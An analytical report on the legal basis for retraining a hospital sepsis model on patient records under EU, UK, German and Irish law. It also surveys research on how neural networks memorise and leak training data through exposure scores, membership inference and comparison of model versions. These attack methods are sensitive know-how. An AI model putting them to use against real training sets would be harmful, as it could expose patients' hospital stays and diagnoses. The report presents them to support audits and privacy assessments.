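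The secrecy condition determines who may handle the data. It is harder to show that training is "necessary" for care, because a patient's own treatment rarely depends on it, which is also the problem with the contract basis in Article 6. The hospital can argue more convincingly that it needs the data for the "management" of its services. Measuring whether alerts are accurate fits that description well. Recalibrating a model on a few thousand admissions also fits, though less clearly, and sending free-text notes to a vendor for fine-tuning is much harder to justify as management. The best-known regulatory case on medical software suggests that an authority would not treat even testing as care.

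#### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, signed an agreement with DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that warned doctors when blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. To test whether the app was clinically safe, the Trust gave DeepMind identifiable partial records of about 1.6 million patients, going back five years. Most of these patients had no kidney injury. Streams applied a fixed formula published by the health service and did not learn from the records.

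The Trust treated the transfer as direct care, for which British hospitals usually rely on patients' implied consent. Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, disagreed in a letter to the Trust in February 2017. She thought the records had gone to DeepMind to test the app, and that testing was not direct care. Implied consent covers only uses that patients would expect, and someone who had come in for an X-ray would not have expected this one.

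In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection authority, found that the Trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force. The Trust had not told patients enough about the use of their data for them to be able to object, and its contract with DeepMind was inadequate. The Commissioner was also not persuaded that a safety test needed 1.6 million records. The clinical value of the app did not change the finding. The office did not fine the Trust, but required it to find a proper legal basis, carry out a privacy impact assessment and commission an audit.

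The case predates the GDPR and binds no EU authority. But the old Act also had an exception for "medical purposes", which included the management of healthcare services, so the case is hard to dismiss just because the two laws are worded differently. The Trust ran a finished formula on the records, which leaves nothing behind in the software, whereas fine-tuning the sepsis model changes the software itself and may leave traces of patients in it.

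The hospital can fairly reply that Streams was not yet in use when the Trust handed over the records, whereas the sepsis model already scores patients every day and its wrong alerts are harming their care now. That strengthens the hospital's case for a small, targeted repair, but not a vendor's case for using five years of notes to build a better product.

### Public health and device safety

Article 9(2)(i) covers processing necessary for public health, including ensuring high standards of quality and safety in healthcare and medical devices. It applies only under an EU or national law with specific safeguards, in particular professional secrecy.

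A vendor could point to Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to collect data on how their devices perform after sale and to use that data, among other things, to identify ways to improve performance and safety. This supports collecting the data needed to detect drift, investigate missed cases and decide whether the sepsis model needs a correction.

The argument is weaker for the training itself. A duty to identify improvements does not clearly require or permit a manufacturer to make them by training on patients' notes, and the Regulation leaves data protection law in place. Article 9(2)(i) also requires necessity. A manufacturer that could fix the fault by converting lactate values to the old scale would struggle to show that safety required fine-tuning. The argument would be much stronger if retraining were the only remedy for a dangerous fault, but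 the manufacturer would need to show this with test results.

### Research under national law

Under Article 9(2)(j), an organisation may process sensitive data for scientific research if an EU or national law allows it. That law must be proportionate and include specific measures to protect patients. The hospital therefore cannot rely on the compatibility rule for research alone. It also needs a law that lifts the prohibition on processing sensitive data, and these laws differ widely.

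#### Germany

Germany's Health Data Use Act came into force in March 2024. Section 6 allows a healthcare provider to reuse the treatment records it already holds, without consent, where this is necessary for one of three groups of purposes:

- quality assurance and patient safety
- medical, rehabilitative and nursing research
- statistics, including health reporting

The provider must pseudonymise the records, and anonymise them as soon as the purpose allows. It must limit access to them and inform the public in general terms about what it does. The section largely prohibits the provider from passing the data on to third parties, with a narrow exception for publicly funded research networks.

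Section 6 does not list AI training among its purposes, but it is more natural to read it as allowing a hospital to fine-tune a sepsis model to correct a fault, since this serves patient safety, provided the hospital needs the records to do so. A strict reader could conclude that lawmakers left AI out of section 6 deliberately, because the German rules on the national database of insurance claims do name the training, validation and testing of AI systems.

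This rule affects the hospital's three plans differently. If the hospital retrains the model itself, it is in the position section 6 describes. A vendor that fine-tunes a copy for this hospital alone can probably take part too, because the GDPR's definition of a third party excludes processors. A vendor that trains its own product is a third party, so the ban on passing data on prevents it from taking part, however good its research protocol is.

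#### Ireland

In Ireland, by contrast, the Health Research Regulations of 2018 make the patient's explicit consent a mandatory safeguard in health research, in addition to an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception. Health research includes work on new devices and services for diagnosis and treatment. A researcher who cannot obtain consent can apply to a national committee, which may waive the requirement if the public interest in the research significantly outweighs the public interest in obtaining consent. A 2021 amendment relaxed the rule for low-risk reviews of existing charts by the hospital's own staff, with approval from an ethics committee.

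For the 20,000 admissions, an Irish hospital would probably have to ask the committee. A German hospital could start once it had pseudonymised the records, published its notice and met the GDPR's other duties. The Irish hospital could still measure the model's calibration as clinical audit, which falls outside the research rules, but fine-tuning a model that the vendor hopes to sell or publish research about looks much more like research.

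The Digital Omnibus could make it easier to classify retraining as research. The recitals in the June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) allow researchers to apply their results commercially, but the controller would have to show, case by case, that its work has the objective features of research. A vendor with a genuine study would benefit, but it would still need the statute that Article 9(2)(j) requires.

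### The European Health Data Space

The EU's Regulation 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space, also sets rules for the secondary use of health records, meaning use for purposes other than the patient's care. These rules apply from 26 March 2029, except for some categories, such as genomic and clinical trial data, which follow in March 2031. Until the rules apply, a hospital has to work with Article 9 and its own country's law.

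The system will work through a health data access body in each country:

1. A company, university or authority applies for the data it needs and explains the purpose, the safeguards and its Article 6 basis.
2. The access body checks the application and normally decides within three months, which it can extend by three more. A permit can run for up to ten years.
3. Hospitals and other holders supply the records, and the access body makes them available in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where approved users can analyse data without taking them away.
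4. The user trains or tests its algorithm inside that environment.
5. The user takes out only results that contain no personal data.

Article 53 of the Regulation permits training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems. The training must form part of health-related research that contributes to public health or to safe, high-quality care, and it must aim to benefit patients or other end users. The Regulation forbids using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance.

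This would give a vendor that retrains its product for all customers a route it currently lacks in EU law, one that explicitly covers its activity. Even with a permit, the vendor still needs its own Article 6 basis. It must use anonymous data if they would serve the purpose, and if it needs pseudonymised records, it must explain why.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving reasons, and can change their minds later. An opt-out applies only to later permits, so a patient who objects after the access body has approved the vendor's project stays in that data set. Countries may also override opt-outs for certain important public purposes. This protection is weaker than Irish consent but stronger than the German section 6, which has no opt-out of its own and leaves patients with whatever right to object the GDPR gives them.

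The rule that only anonymous results may be taken out is easy to apply to a table of averages. It is harder to apply to a trained sepsis model, because the model's parameter file has to stay inside if it still holds personal data. The access body would have to apply something like the EDPB's anonymity test. If the model failed, the vendor would have paid for a permit, cleaned the data and trained a good model that it could not install in any hospital.

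The Regulation also forbids users to re-identify the people in the data. The Commission's original recital on the definition of personal data, reproduced with member states' comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), gave this ban as an example of a legal prohibition that can make identification unlikely. On that reasoning, coded records and models trained on them might not have counted as personal data for a vendor working under a permit. Governments removed the proposed definition. Malta strongly supported the deletions in that part of the text, and Austria wanted the existing definition left alone. Cornelißen's account of the October text confirms that the existing definition stays, and that coded data become personal data again when they reach someone who can identify the patient.

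### The proposed exception for AI

The Digital Omnibus would add an eleventh exception, Article 9(2)(k), for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI. The exception is much narrower than its title suggests, so it would not fully solve the problem for vendors.

The Commission proposed the exception because developers of large models collect huge amounts of text, some of which reveals people's illnesses, religion or sexuality whether or not the developer wants it to. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), a commentary by a privacy professional, describes the November 2025 version as three steps. The developer first tries to avoid collecting sensitive data, then erases any it finds. If erasing the data would take disproportionate effort, the developer must at least keep it out of the model's outputs and out of other people's hands. Even in this first version, the exception applied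 only if the developer did not need the sensitive data for its purpose.

The Council then tightened the text in four ways, listed on ztfr.eu. The exception would cover only data that remain in a data set "incidentally and residually". A developer could avoid erasure only if it were impossible or manifestly disproportionate. The developer would also have to check regularly that its safeguards work, and document them throughout the system's life. Denmark complained in June 2026 that these changes and the removal of the article on legitimate interest made it hard to see any real simplification for AI. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that governments were due to approve the package at the end of that month, but a group led by Germany asked for more time.

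The October position kept the exception narrow. According to Cornelißen, a company may not collect sensitive data on purpose and must delete any that it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

The June draft's recital 33 explains the intended limits in more detail, and the hospital's file fails on every one:

| Condition in the June draft | The 20,000 admissions |
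|---|---|
| The controller did not intend to process sensitive data | The hospital selected the records because they are health records |
| The data are not necessary for the purpose | A sepsis model cannot learn without lactate values and diagnoses |
| The controller tries to filter sensitive data out at collection | Filtering would remove the whole data set |
| The AI system did not acquire or receive the data directly while in use | The model received many of these values when it scored the patients |

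Under the recital, a controller such as the hospital that needs sensitive data must rely on the existing exceptions in points (a) to (j), or on other EU law such as the AI Act's rules on detecting and correcting bias. Those rules might let a hospital or vendor use ethnicity data to check whether the sepsis model misses more cases in one group, but they do not cover a general model update. Their strict conditions, summarised by ztfr.eu, include a ban on passing the data to third parties and a duty to delete them once the bias is corrected.

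The last condition in the table applies well beyond hospitals because it concerns deployment data. On the June wording, the bank could not use the exception to retrain on the customer's sentence about chemotherapy, because the customer typed it while the chatbot was in use. That would be the case even though the bank never sought health data and an exception for incidental data might seem designed for such systems. Cornelißen does not mention this limit in his account of the October text. If negotiators have dropped it, the bank would be in a considerably better position, but the hospital would not, because its file also fails the other three conditions.

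The exception could still help a hospital indirectly if its vendor starts from a general language model that another company trained on web pages, some of which describe people's illnesses. Article 9(2)(k) might cover traces of that health data in the base model, provided that the developer had filtered its training data and contained what was left. Fine-tuning the model on the hospital's notes would be a separate act of processing that needs its own exception.

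Two of the criticisms in ztfr.eu would matter in practice. The exception supplies no Article 6 basis, so the balancing test still applies, and the text does not define key terms such as "disproportionate effort". The June recital gives one example of such effort, where removing memorised data would require re-engineering the model. Many developers would say this is true of every large network they have trained. If authorities agree, developers would usually contain memorised data and rarely erase it, and the protection of patients whose details ended up in a model would depend on how well its developer can stop the model from revealing them.

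## How neural networks memorise training records

Networks memorise single records because the training program lowers the loss on every record, typical or unique, by the same procedure. Suppose one of the hospital's 20,000 admissions is a woman with a rare blood disorder who developed sepsis while her lactate was normal. From the general pattern, the model estimates her risk at 2%, so her loss is 3.9, compared with 0.2 for a man with sepsis whose risk it estimates at 80%. For this kind of loss, the size of the slope with respect to the model's raw score is one minus the probability of the true outcome, which is 0.98 for her and 0.2 for him. Her record therefore pushes the parameters about five times as hard. If no other record resembles hers, the program can lower her loss only by fitting something peculiar to her, such as an unusual combination of drugs, and a large network has enough spare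 parameters to do so.

### Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of a record's label, meaning the outcome attached to it:

memorisation = P(correct on the record after training with it) − P(correct on the record after training without it)

Training is partly random, so the probabilities are taken over many runs. If 95 of 100 models trained with the woman's record predict her sepsis, but only 10 of 100 trained without it do, her score is 0.85. The man's score is close to 0 because the model can learn the right answer from other patients' records. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score exceeds a value such as 0.5.

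He then argued that the most accurate model has to memorise some labels:

1. A population consists of many subgroups, a few common and a long tail of rare ones.
2. A data set of n records contains some subgroups only once.
3. Some of these single records come from subgroups that make up roughly 1 in n of the population, so similar cases will keep turning up. Others are outliers that will hardly ever recur.
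4. A training program that has only one record from a subgroup cannot tell which kind it is.
5. Fitting a record from a 1-in-n subgroup improves later predictions for that subgroup, and fitting an outlier costs almost nothing. The best policy is therefore to fit them all, outliers included.

Feldman calculated how much a program's error rate rises if it does not fit records that are the only one from their subgroup. The calculation uses 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are then the only one from their subgroup. With ten equally common outcomes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a program that fits none of these single records has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

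The argument depends on four conditions. Subgroups with a frequency near 1 in n must add up to a sizeable share of the population. The other records must not already reveal the outcome. Learning one patient's outcome must help predict outcomes for similar patients. Finally, the recorded outcome must be more likely to be right than any alternative, which is doubtful for sepsis because doctors do not always recognise or code it consistently. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors can harm a model when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical data sets.

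In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets and, for each photograph, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. Memorisation mattered far less for handwritten digits, which vary little and come with many examples of each kind.

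The average benefit was therefore small and came mostly from unusual cases. The model's accuracy on nearly 3% of the ImageNet test photographs depended markedly on memorised training photographs, usually just one. If clinical data behave similarly, the records a model memorises most strongly are also those that most improve its predictions for similar patients. Limiting memorisation would then protect the privacy of the patients in those records but make the model worse for others with the same rare condition. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help a model with new combinations of rare features.

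Feldman's theorem is about memorising outcomes, so it does not explain why a sepsis model would store the fact that a patient is the village priest. Networks trained on text nevertheless store details of this kind.

### Measuring memorisation with planted strings

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing a made-up social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small network to predict the next character. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number. To measure the effect, they proposed a score called exposure. A hospital could apply it to a 10-digit patient number in this way:

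1. Draw a 10-digit number at random and put it into a fixed sentence, such as "The patient number is" followed by the digits.
2. Add the sentence to the training text once, and add other such sentences several times each.
3. Train the model exactly as planned for the real version.
4. Rank all 10 billion possible numbers by the probability that the model gives to the sentence containing them.
5. Calculate the exposure:

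exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Guesses needed, in order of rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 23.3 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10.0 | 10 million |
| 5,000,000,000 | 1.0 | 5 billion, the same as guessing blindly |

Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses. Ranking 10 billion strings takes a long time, so researchers compare the planted string with a random sample or fit a curve to the sample's scores. If exposure is high, someone who can query the model's probabilities could find the number with far fewer guesses, though the model will not necessarily produce it in ordinary use.

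The researchers also trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed American energy company, and recovered three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they were looking for.

Stopping training when results on held-out data start to worsen, the usual check for overfitting, did not prevent memorisation. In one experiment, exposure rose while the model was still improving and peaked when its results on held-out data were best. Two standard remedies for overfitting made no significant difference: weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Of the defences tested, only differentially private training, which limits the influence of each record, removed the effect. Equal performance on old and new patients therefore does not show that a vendor's model has stored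 nothing.

The exposure measure works for models that assign probabilities to sequences. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that classifiers need a variant of the measure because they give no probability for a text. A sepsis model that outputs only a risk score would therefore need the variant, while the original measure would suit a language model that the vendor trains on the nursing notes.

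### Membership inference and its error rates

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that models trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable to it. One of the paper's data sets consisted of hospital discharge records. The attacker already has the record and learns only that it was used in training. That would reveal a hospital stay if the model was trained on general admissions records, or a diagnosis if it was trained only on an HIV clinic's patients.

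The simplest way to test whether a record was in a model's training data is to check whether the model's loss on it is low. But an easy record has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) ran this test on an image classifier, using equal numbers of images from inside and outside its training data. The test was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.

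Their own method, the likelihood-ratio test, judges each record against its own baseline. The tester trains many comparison models, half with the record and half without it, and notes how confidently each predicts the record's true outcome. This produces two bell curves of scores. The tester then compares how probable the real model's score is under each:

ratio = probability of the score if the record was in the training set ÷ probability of the score if it was not

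Suppose that the comparison models trained with a patient's record score 4 on average and those trained without it score 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the vendor's model scores 3.5, the ratio is e^(−0.125) ÷ e^(−3.125), so that score is about 20 times as probable if the vendor used the record as if it did not.

Any such test has a true-positive rate, the share of members it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of non-members it flags by mistake. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. To show why, the table compares a cautious test with a loose one, each used by someone who has the records of 1,000,000 people in the region and wants to find the 20,000 whose admissions trained the sepsis model.

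| | Cautious test | Loose test |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 10% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 40% |
| Members flagged, out of 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Non-members flagged, out of 980,000 | 980 | 392,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are members | 67% | 3% |

The cautious test misses nine in ten members of the training set but still gives a reliable answer about 2,000 patients. The loose test finds six times as many members, but it is almost useless because it is little more accurate than picking people at random, which would be right 2% of the time.

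Averages such as accuracy and the AUROC hide this difference. A test that identified 0.1% of members with certainty and guessed at random for everyone else would have an AUROC barely above 0.5, even though those members would have lost their privacy. On the image classifier, the likelihood-ratio test was only slightly more accurate overall than the simple loss test (64% against 59%), but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found 8.4% of members, while the loss test found practically none.

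### How much language models reveal

Early extraction studies showed that outsiders could recover training text from a trained model. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that in 2021 researchers found licences, computer code and other duplicated text in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recovered personal identifiers. In 2023, another group extracted training text word for word from ChatGPT. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models, although most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. Famous books appear on the web in many copies and quotations, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a nursing note that occurs once in its training data.

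Barmina and colleagues measured how much text models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. They tested OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters, and two models with 7 billion. They checked every output against the complete training data, which was possible only because the developers had published it. When the researchers prompted the models with the openings of training documents, between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 outputs were copies of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words). With ordinary sentences as prompts, at most 3 in 10,000 were. With no prompt, or just one common word, the models reproduced at least as much as with training openings in three of the four combinations of model and data. Most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

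Membership inference on large language models has produced weaker results than on image classifiers. The likelihood-ratio test takes a lot of compute because the tester has to train many comparison models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When each model went through its training data once, as is common for large models, the AUROC stayed below 0.7.

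Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 tests that need less compute on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.68. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. When they reran tests without this matching, the AUROC changed by as much as 0.42. For example, if the members are old articles and the non-members are new ones, a test can succeed by telling old from new. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, cite earlier work in which "blind" methods, which never query the model, beat published tests on the same data.

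Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, report a much higher average AUROC of 0.873. They turned each text into multiple-choice questions and put them to six models, including GPT-4o. Before relying on that figure, readers would need a blind method's score on the same four data sets, because a high blind score would mean that part of the result comes from differences between the texts.

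An attacker can also sometimes infer that a record was in the training data without being able to extract it. Of the 1,000 documents that Hayes and colleagues' test ranked as the most likely members of the training data, 713 were members. They could not extract any of these with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An audit that checks only whether a model reproduces its training text can therefore miss that the model reveals who was in the data.

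### What raises the risk

Repetition in the training data strongly increases memorisation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted a number in the training data of a translation model with 100,000 sentence pairs. A single insertion made the number about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four insertions were enough for the model to memorise it completely. Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion tool for email, trained on about a billion word sequences, and a string inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. The researchers attribute the low figure to the volume of data, which meant that the model processed each string fewer times. In hospital records, repetition is easy to overlook. Doctors copy paragraphs from one day's note to the next, and a patient with eight admissions may have the same family history in all eight.

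More passes over the data have a similar effect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes, the AUROC of their test rose from 0.57 to 0.80. With a smaller model, two passes over half the data gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for one pass over all of it, though both runs processed the same amount of text.

The effect of model size depends on the data. When Hayes and colleagues kept the training set fixed at about 8.3 million documents, membership tests worked better on larger models. When they enlarged the data in proportion to the model, the trend disappeared, and the model with 1 billion parameters was less vulnerable than the one with 85 million. Shi and colleagues found that these tests improved as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off. A vendor that fine-tunes on 20,000 admissions has a fixed and fairly small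 data set, so the fixed-data result probably fits its case best, which would mean that a larger model carries more risk.

Rare records are easier to identify as training data. In image experiments by Carlini, Chien and colleagues, losses on unusual pictures differed clearly between models trained with them and models trained without them. For ordinary pictures, the two sets of losses could overlap almost completely. A test result averaged over all patients therefore understates the risk to a patient with a rare blood disorder. Hayes and colleagues found that longer documents and those processed late in training were also easier to detect.

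Fine-tuning combines several of these conditions. The hospital's records come last, the data set is small, and the program usually goes through it more than once. The low scores for large language models come mostly from training on vast data in a single pass, so a hospital can take little reassurance from them. Comparing the model before and after the update may also reveal more than examining either version alone. Further training does not reliably erase earlier data either. Barmina and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which was a version of the other that its developers had trained further, mostly on Danish text. The extra training reduced long word-for-word copying of the original data only modestly.

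### Can membership inference prove that a record was used?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that these attacks, which test whether a record was in the training data, cannot prove that a commercial model was trained on it. Convincing proof requires showing that the test would rarely flag the record if the company had left it out. Measuring that means training the same model again without the record, but an outsider does not know the full training set and cannot afford the training.

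Researchers often check a test of whether a model was trained on a document by running it on documents published after the training data ends. This fails because newer documents differ in style and subject. Comparing a published text with alternatives the writer could have chosen also fails, because other people write about the published version. Even if a developer removed every page of the Harry Potter books from the training data, the model would still give the hero's name a higher probability than an invented one, since the name appears so often in reviews and fan pages.

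Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests also frequently flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was. They conclude that the tests can identify a memorised subgroup but cannot reliably show which of its records the developer used. If the woman with the rare blood disorder has a sister with the same disorder and similar blood values, a test might flag both.

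These arguments are convincing where a patient or regulator has only outside access, but they apply much less to a hospital or vendor auditing its own model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes the two settings and describes internal auditing as a stress test before deployment that supports a data protection impact assessment. The vendor knows which admissions it trained on and can train comparison models without some of them, so it can measure the false-positive rate directly. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is feasible when researchers control a small training set, and 20,000 admissions is small for machine learning.

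Outsiders can sometimes obtain sound evidence that a model was trained on particular data. Zhang and colleagues describe three routes: random planted strings, statistical watermarks hidden in text before its release, and extraction of long passages that a model is unlikely to produce by chance. For planted strings, the probability of a false accusation is at most the cut-off rank divided by the number of possible strings. If the hospital plants a random 10-digit number and decides in advance to accept any rank up to 1,000, the probability is at most 1 in 10 million. The hospital must draw the number at random and keep it out of other documents, so real patient numbers assigned in order of admission would not work.

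A good audit result is also limited to the tests the auditor ran. Several earlier membership tests found practically none of the image classifier's members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An auditor who relied on them in 2020 would have passed a model from which the likelihood-ratio test later picked out one member in twelve. Patients who want to know whether their records were used can ask the hospital instead of testing the model. The hospital has to answer under their right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, and it should still have the list of admissions it sent to the vendor.

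## What successive model versions reveal about newly added data

Most membership tests examine a single model. After retraining, anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one and look for traces of the added records. Those records are also easier to trace than most, because fine-tuning on a small, recent data set tends to increase memorisation.

### How the comparison works

The principle is easiest to see with an average. Suppose a hospital publishes the average lactate value of 100 patients as 2.0 and, after one more admission, publishes a new average of 2.1. Neither figure alone reveals much about anyone. Together they give the new patient's value, which points to a critical illness:

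(101 × 2.1) − (100 × 2.0) = 12.1

For a predictive model, the tester compares the loss on a patient's record under the two versions. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, use two measures:

difference = loss under the new model − loss under the old model

ratio = (loss under the new model + c) ÷ (loss under the old model + c)

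Here c is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable when the old loss is close to zero. A large fall in loss suggests the record was in the update. The table uses invented figures for three patients who all developed sepsis.

| Patient | Risk, old model | Risk, new model | Loss, old model | Loss, new model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a rare blood disorder, in the update | 2% | 60% | 3.9 | 0.5 | −3.4 |
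| Patient with a similar disorder, not in the update | 2% | 5% | 3.9 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| Man with typical sepsis, not in the update | 80% | 82% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The change in loss between the two model versions correctly picks out the woman, whereas a test that used only the new model would pick the man, who has the lowest loss although the vendor never trained on his record.

The better measure depends on how the model learns. Jagielski and colleagues worked out two simple cases in which the model takes one training step of size η on a single new record. If the loss is the squared distance between the model and the record, the step multiplies the loss by (1 − 2η)². With η = 0.1, the loss always falls to 64% of its old value, so the ratio identifies the record perfectly. If the loss is the plain distance, the step subtracts η from it, so the difference identifies the record perfectly. Neural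 networks match neither case exactly, and neither measure was always better in the experiments.

The researchers also proved that access to the old version doesn't help a tester who sees only whether each version's answer is right or wrong. The proof assumes that the old model does equally well on the new records and on comparable records outside the update, and that the new model does better on the records it trained on. The result roughly applies to a nurse who sees only whether a sepsis alert fired, but not to someone who can read the exact risk scores.

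### How much a single update reveals

Jagielski and colleagues tested the method on images of clothing, photographs, shopping histories and film reviews. The gain was largest for a small model trained on 1,000 images of clothing and then updated with 10 more. The task was to tell whether an image was from the update. Half of the test images were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Testing the new model alone was right 52% of the time, and comparing the versions was right 79% of the time. When the update contained 320 images, the comparison was right 70% of the time. For shopping histories, the gain was much smaller, from 51% to 58% for the smallest updates.

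Drift can increase the risk. The researchers trained a model to tell animals from vehicles, then updated it on other kinds of animals and vehicles. When the new kinds looked very different from the old ones and the update used only new data, the accuracy of the comparison rose from 56% at the mildest shift to 69% at the strongest. When the new kinds resembled the old ones, it fell from 69% to 56%. Hospitals usually retrain a model because it has begun to fail on current patients, which is closer to the first situation.

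In the experiments with very different images, up to 98% of the records that the test flagged were in the update, and the test found about one in five of the records in the update. The 98% figure depends on half of the tested records coming from the update. At the same error rates, someone searching 1,000,000 people in the region for the hospital's 20,000 patients would flag about 4,000 patients and 4,000 other people. However, the update contained only 50 images, and an update of 20,000 admissions would probably expose each record less.

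The vendor can train on the new records alone or on old and new records together. For small updates, training on both usually revealed less about the new records. For larger updates, training on the new records alone could reveal less, partly because developers then use smaller training steps to avoid overwriting what the model learned earlier. The update size at which this happened differed between data sets, so a vendor would have to test both options on its own data.

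### Recovering data without already having the record

A membership test requires a copy of the record. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) studied what someone without the record could find out when a developer keeps updating a model on small batches of new data (online learning). They ran the same 100 test records through the old and new versions and trained a second network to infer the contents of the update from the changes in the outputs.

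When the update contained one record, this network identified its label with 96% accuracy for photographs and 97% for New York location data, compared with about 10% and 29% for guessing. For both kinds of data, it could also produce a rough copy of the record, with about half the error of a random record with the same label. The results were much weaker when the update contained 100 records. For photographs, the network identified the most common label 29% of the time, almost three times as often as chance, and its copies of individual records were only modestly better than simple substitutes.

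Salem and colleagues call their setting simplified. They assumed in their main experiments that the attacker had similar data and knew the model's design, though they later relaxed both assumptions. Their largest update contained 100 samples, compared with the vendor's 20,000 admissions. The results matter more for a hospital that updates its sepsis model after every discharge, because comparing two consecutive versions might reveal whether the last patient had sepsis.

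Language models can reveal actual wording. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, gave each phrase a differential score, which adds up how much more probable each word became after the update, given the words before it:

score = sum over all words of (probability under the new model − probability under the old model)

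Each word contributes at most 1, so a five-word phrase scores at most 5. Searching for the highest-scoring phrases requires no prior knowledge of the new data. The researchers planted invented phrases in the new version's training data, and in most settings the search ranked the planted phrase first. Phrases made of rare words were the easiest to recover, and some scored highly even when they made up only one in a million words of that data. In clinical notes, such rare words would include surnames and the names of rare diseases.

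They also tested real text. They took a model trained on Reddit comments and updated it with 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. When the search started from the word "Turkey", its second result was a sentence that occurred six times in the messages. The same search on the new model alone did not return that sentence among its first 10,000 results. This happened even though the researchers had followed ordinary good practice and stopped training before the model overfitted.

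The update method made a large difference. One phrase that occurred 12 times in the newsgroup had a score of 22 after full retraining on all the data, and 215 after further training on the newsgroup messages alone. These scores measure the relative change in probability, so they can exceed the number of words. Fine-tuning only on a hospital's notes resembles the second case. Adding public text to the update did not reliably hide the private text, and after full retraining it made almost no difference to the planted phrases.

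Limiting what outsiders could see worked better. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the search recovered less private text when users received only the new model's most probable next words. When they trained the model further on public text after the private data and compared only the final version with the original, the score of a planted phrase fell from about 3.3 to 0.26. This protection depends on keeping the intermediate version secret, so a vendor should not leave it in shared storage or backups.

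### Repeated updates can reveal dates

A tester with access to several versions of a model can try to work out both whether and when a record entered the training data. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in medical data this could reveal when a patient contracted a disease. In their test on photographs, with a model updated eight times, they compared each version with the next and got both answers right 38% of the time, against 6% for guessing. If a hospital followed the Toronto researchers' best schedule, updating its model every 120 days on the latest 60 days of data, a tester who identified the right update could date a patient's stay to within about two months.

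Fu, Hong and Deng (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, extended this to models from which the developer also removes data. Their method tracks a record's score across all the versions to estimate when the record was added or removed. In their example, an online service trains on its users' queries. If someone asks many health questions while ill and later has them removed, the successive versions could reveal a timeline of the illness.

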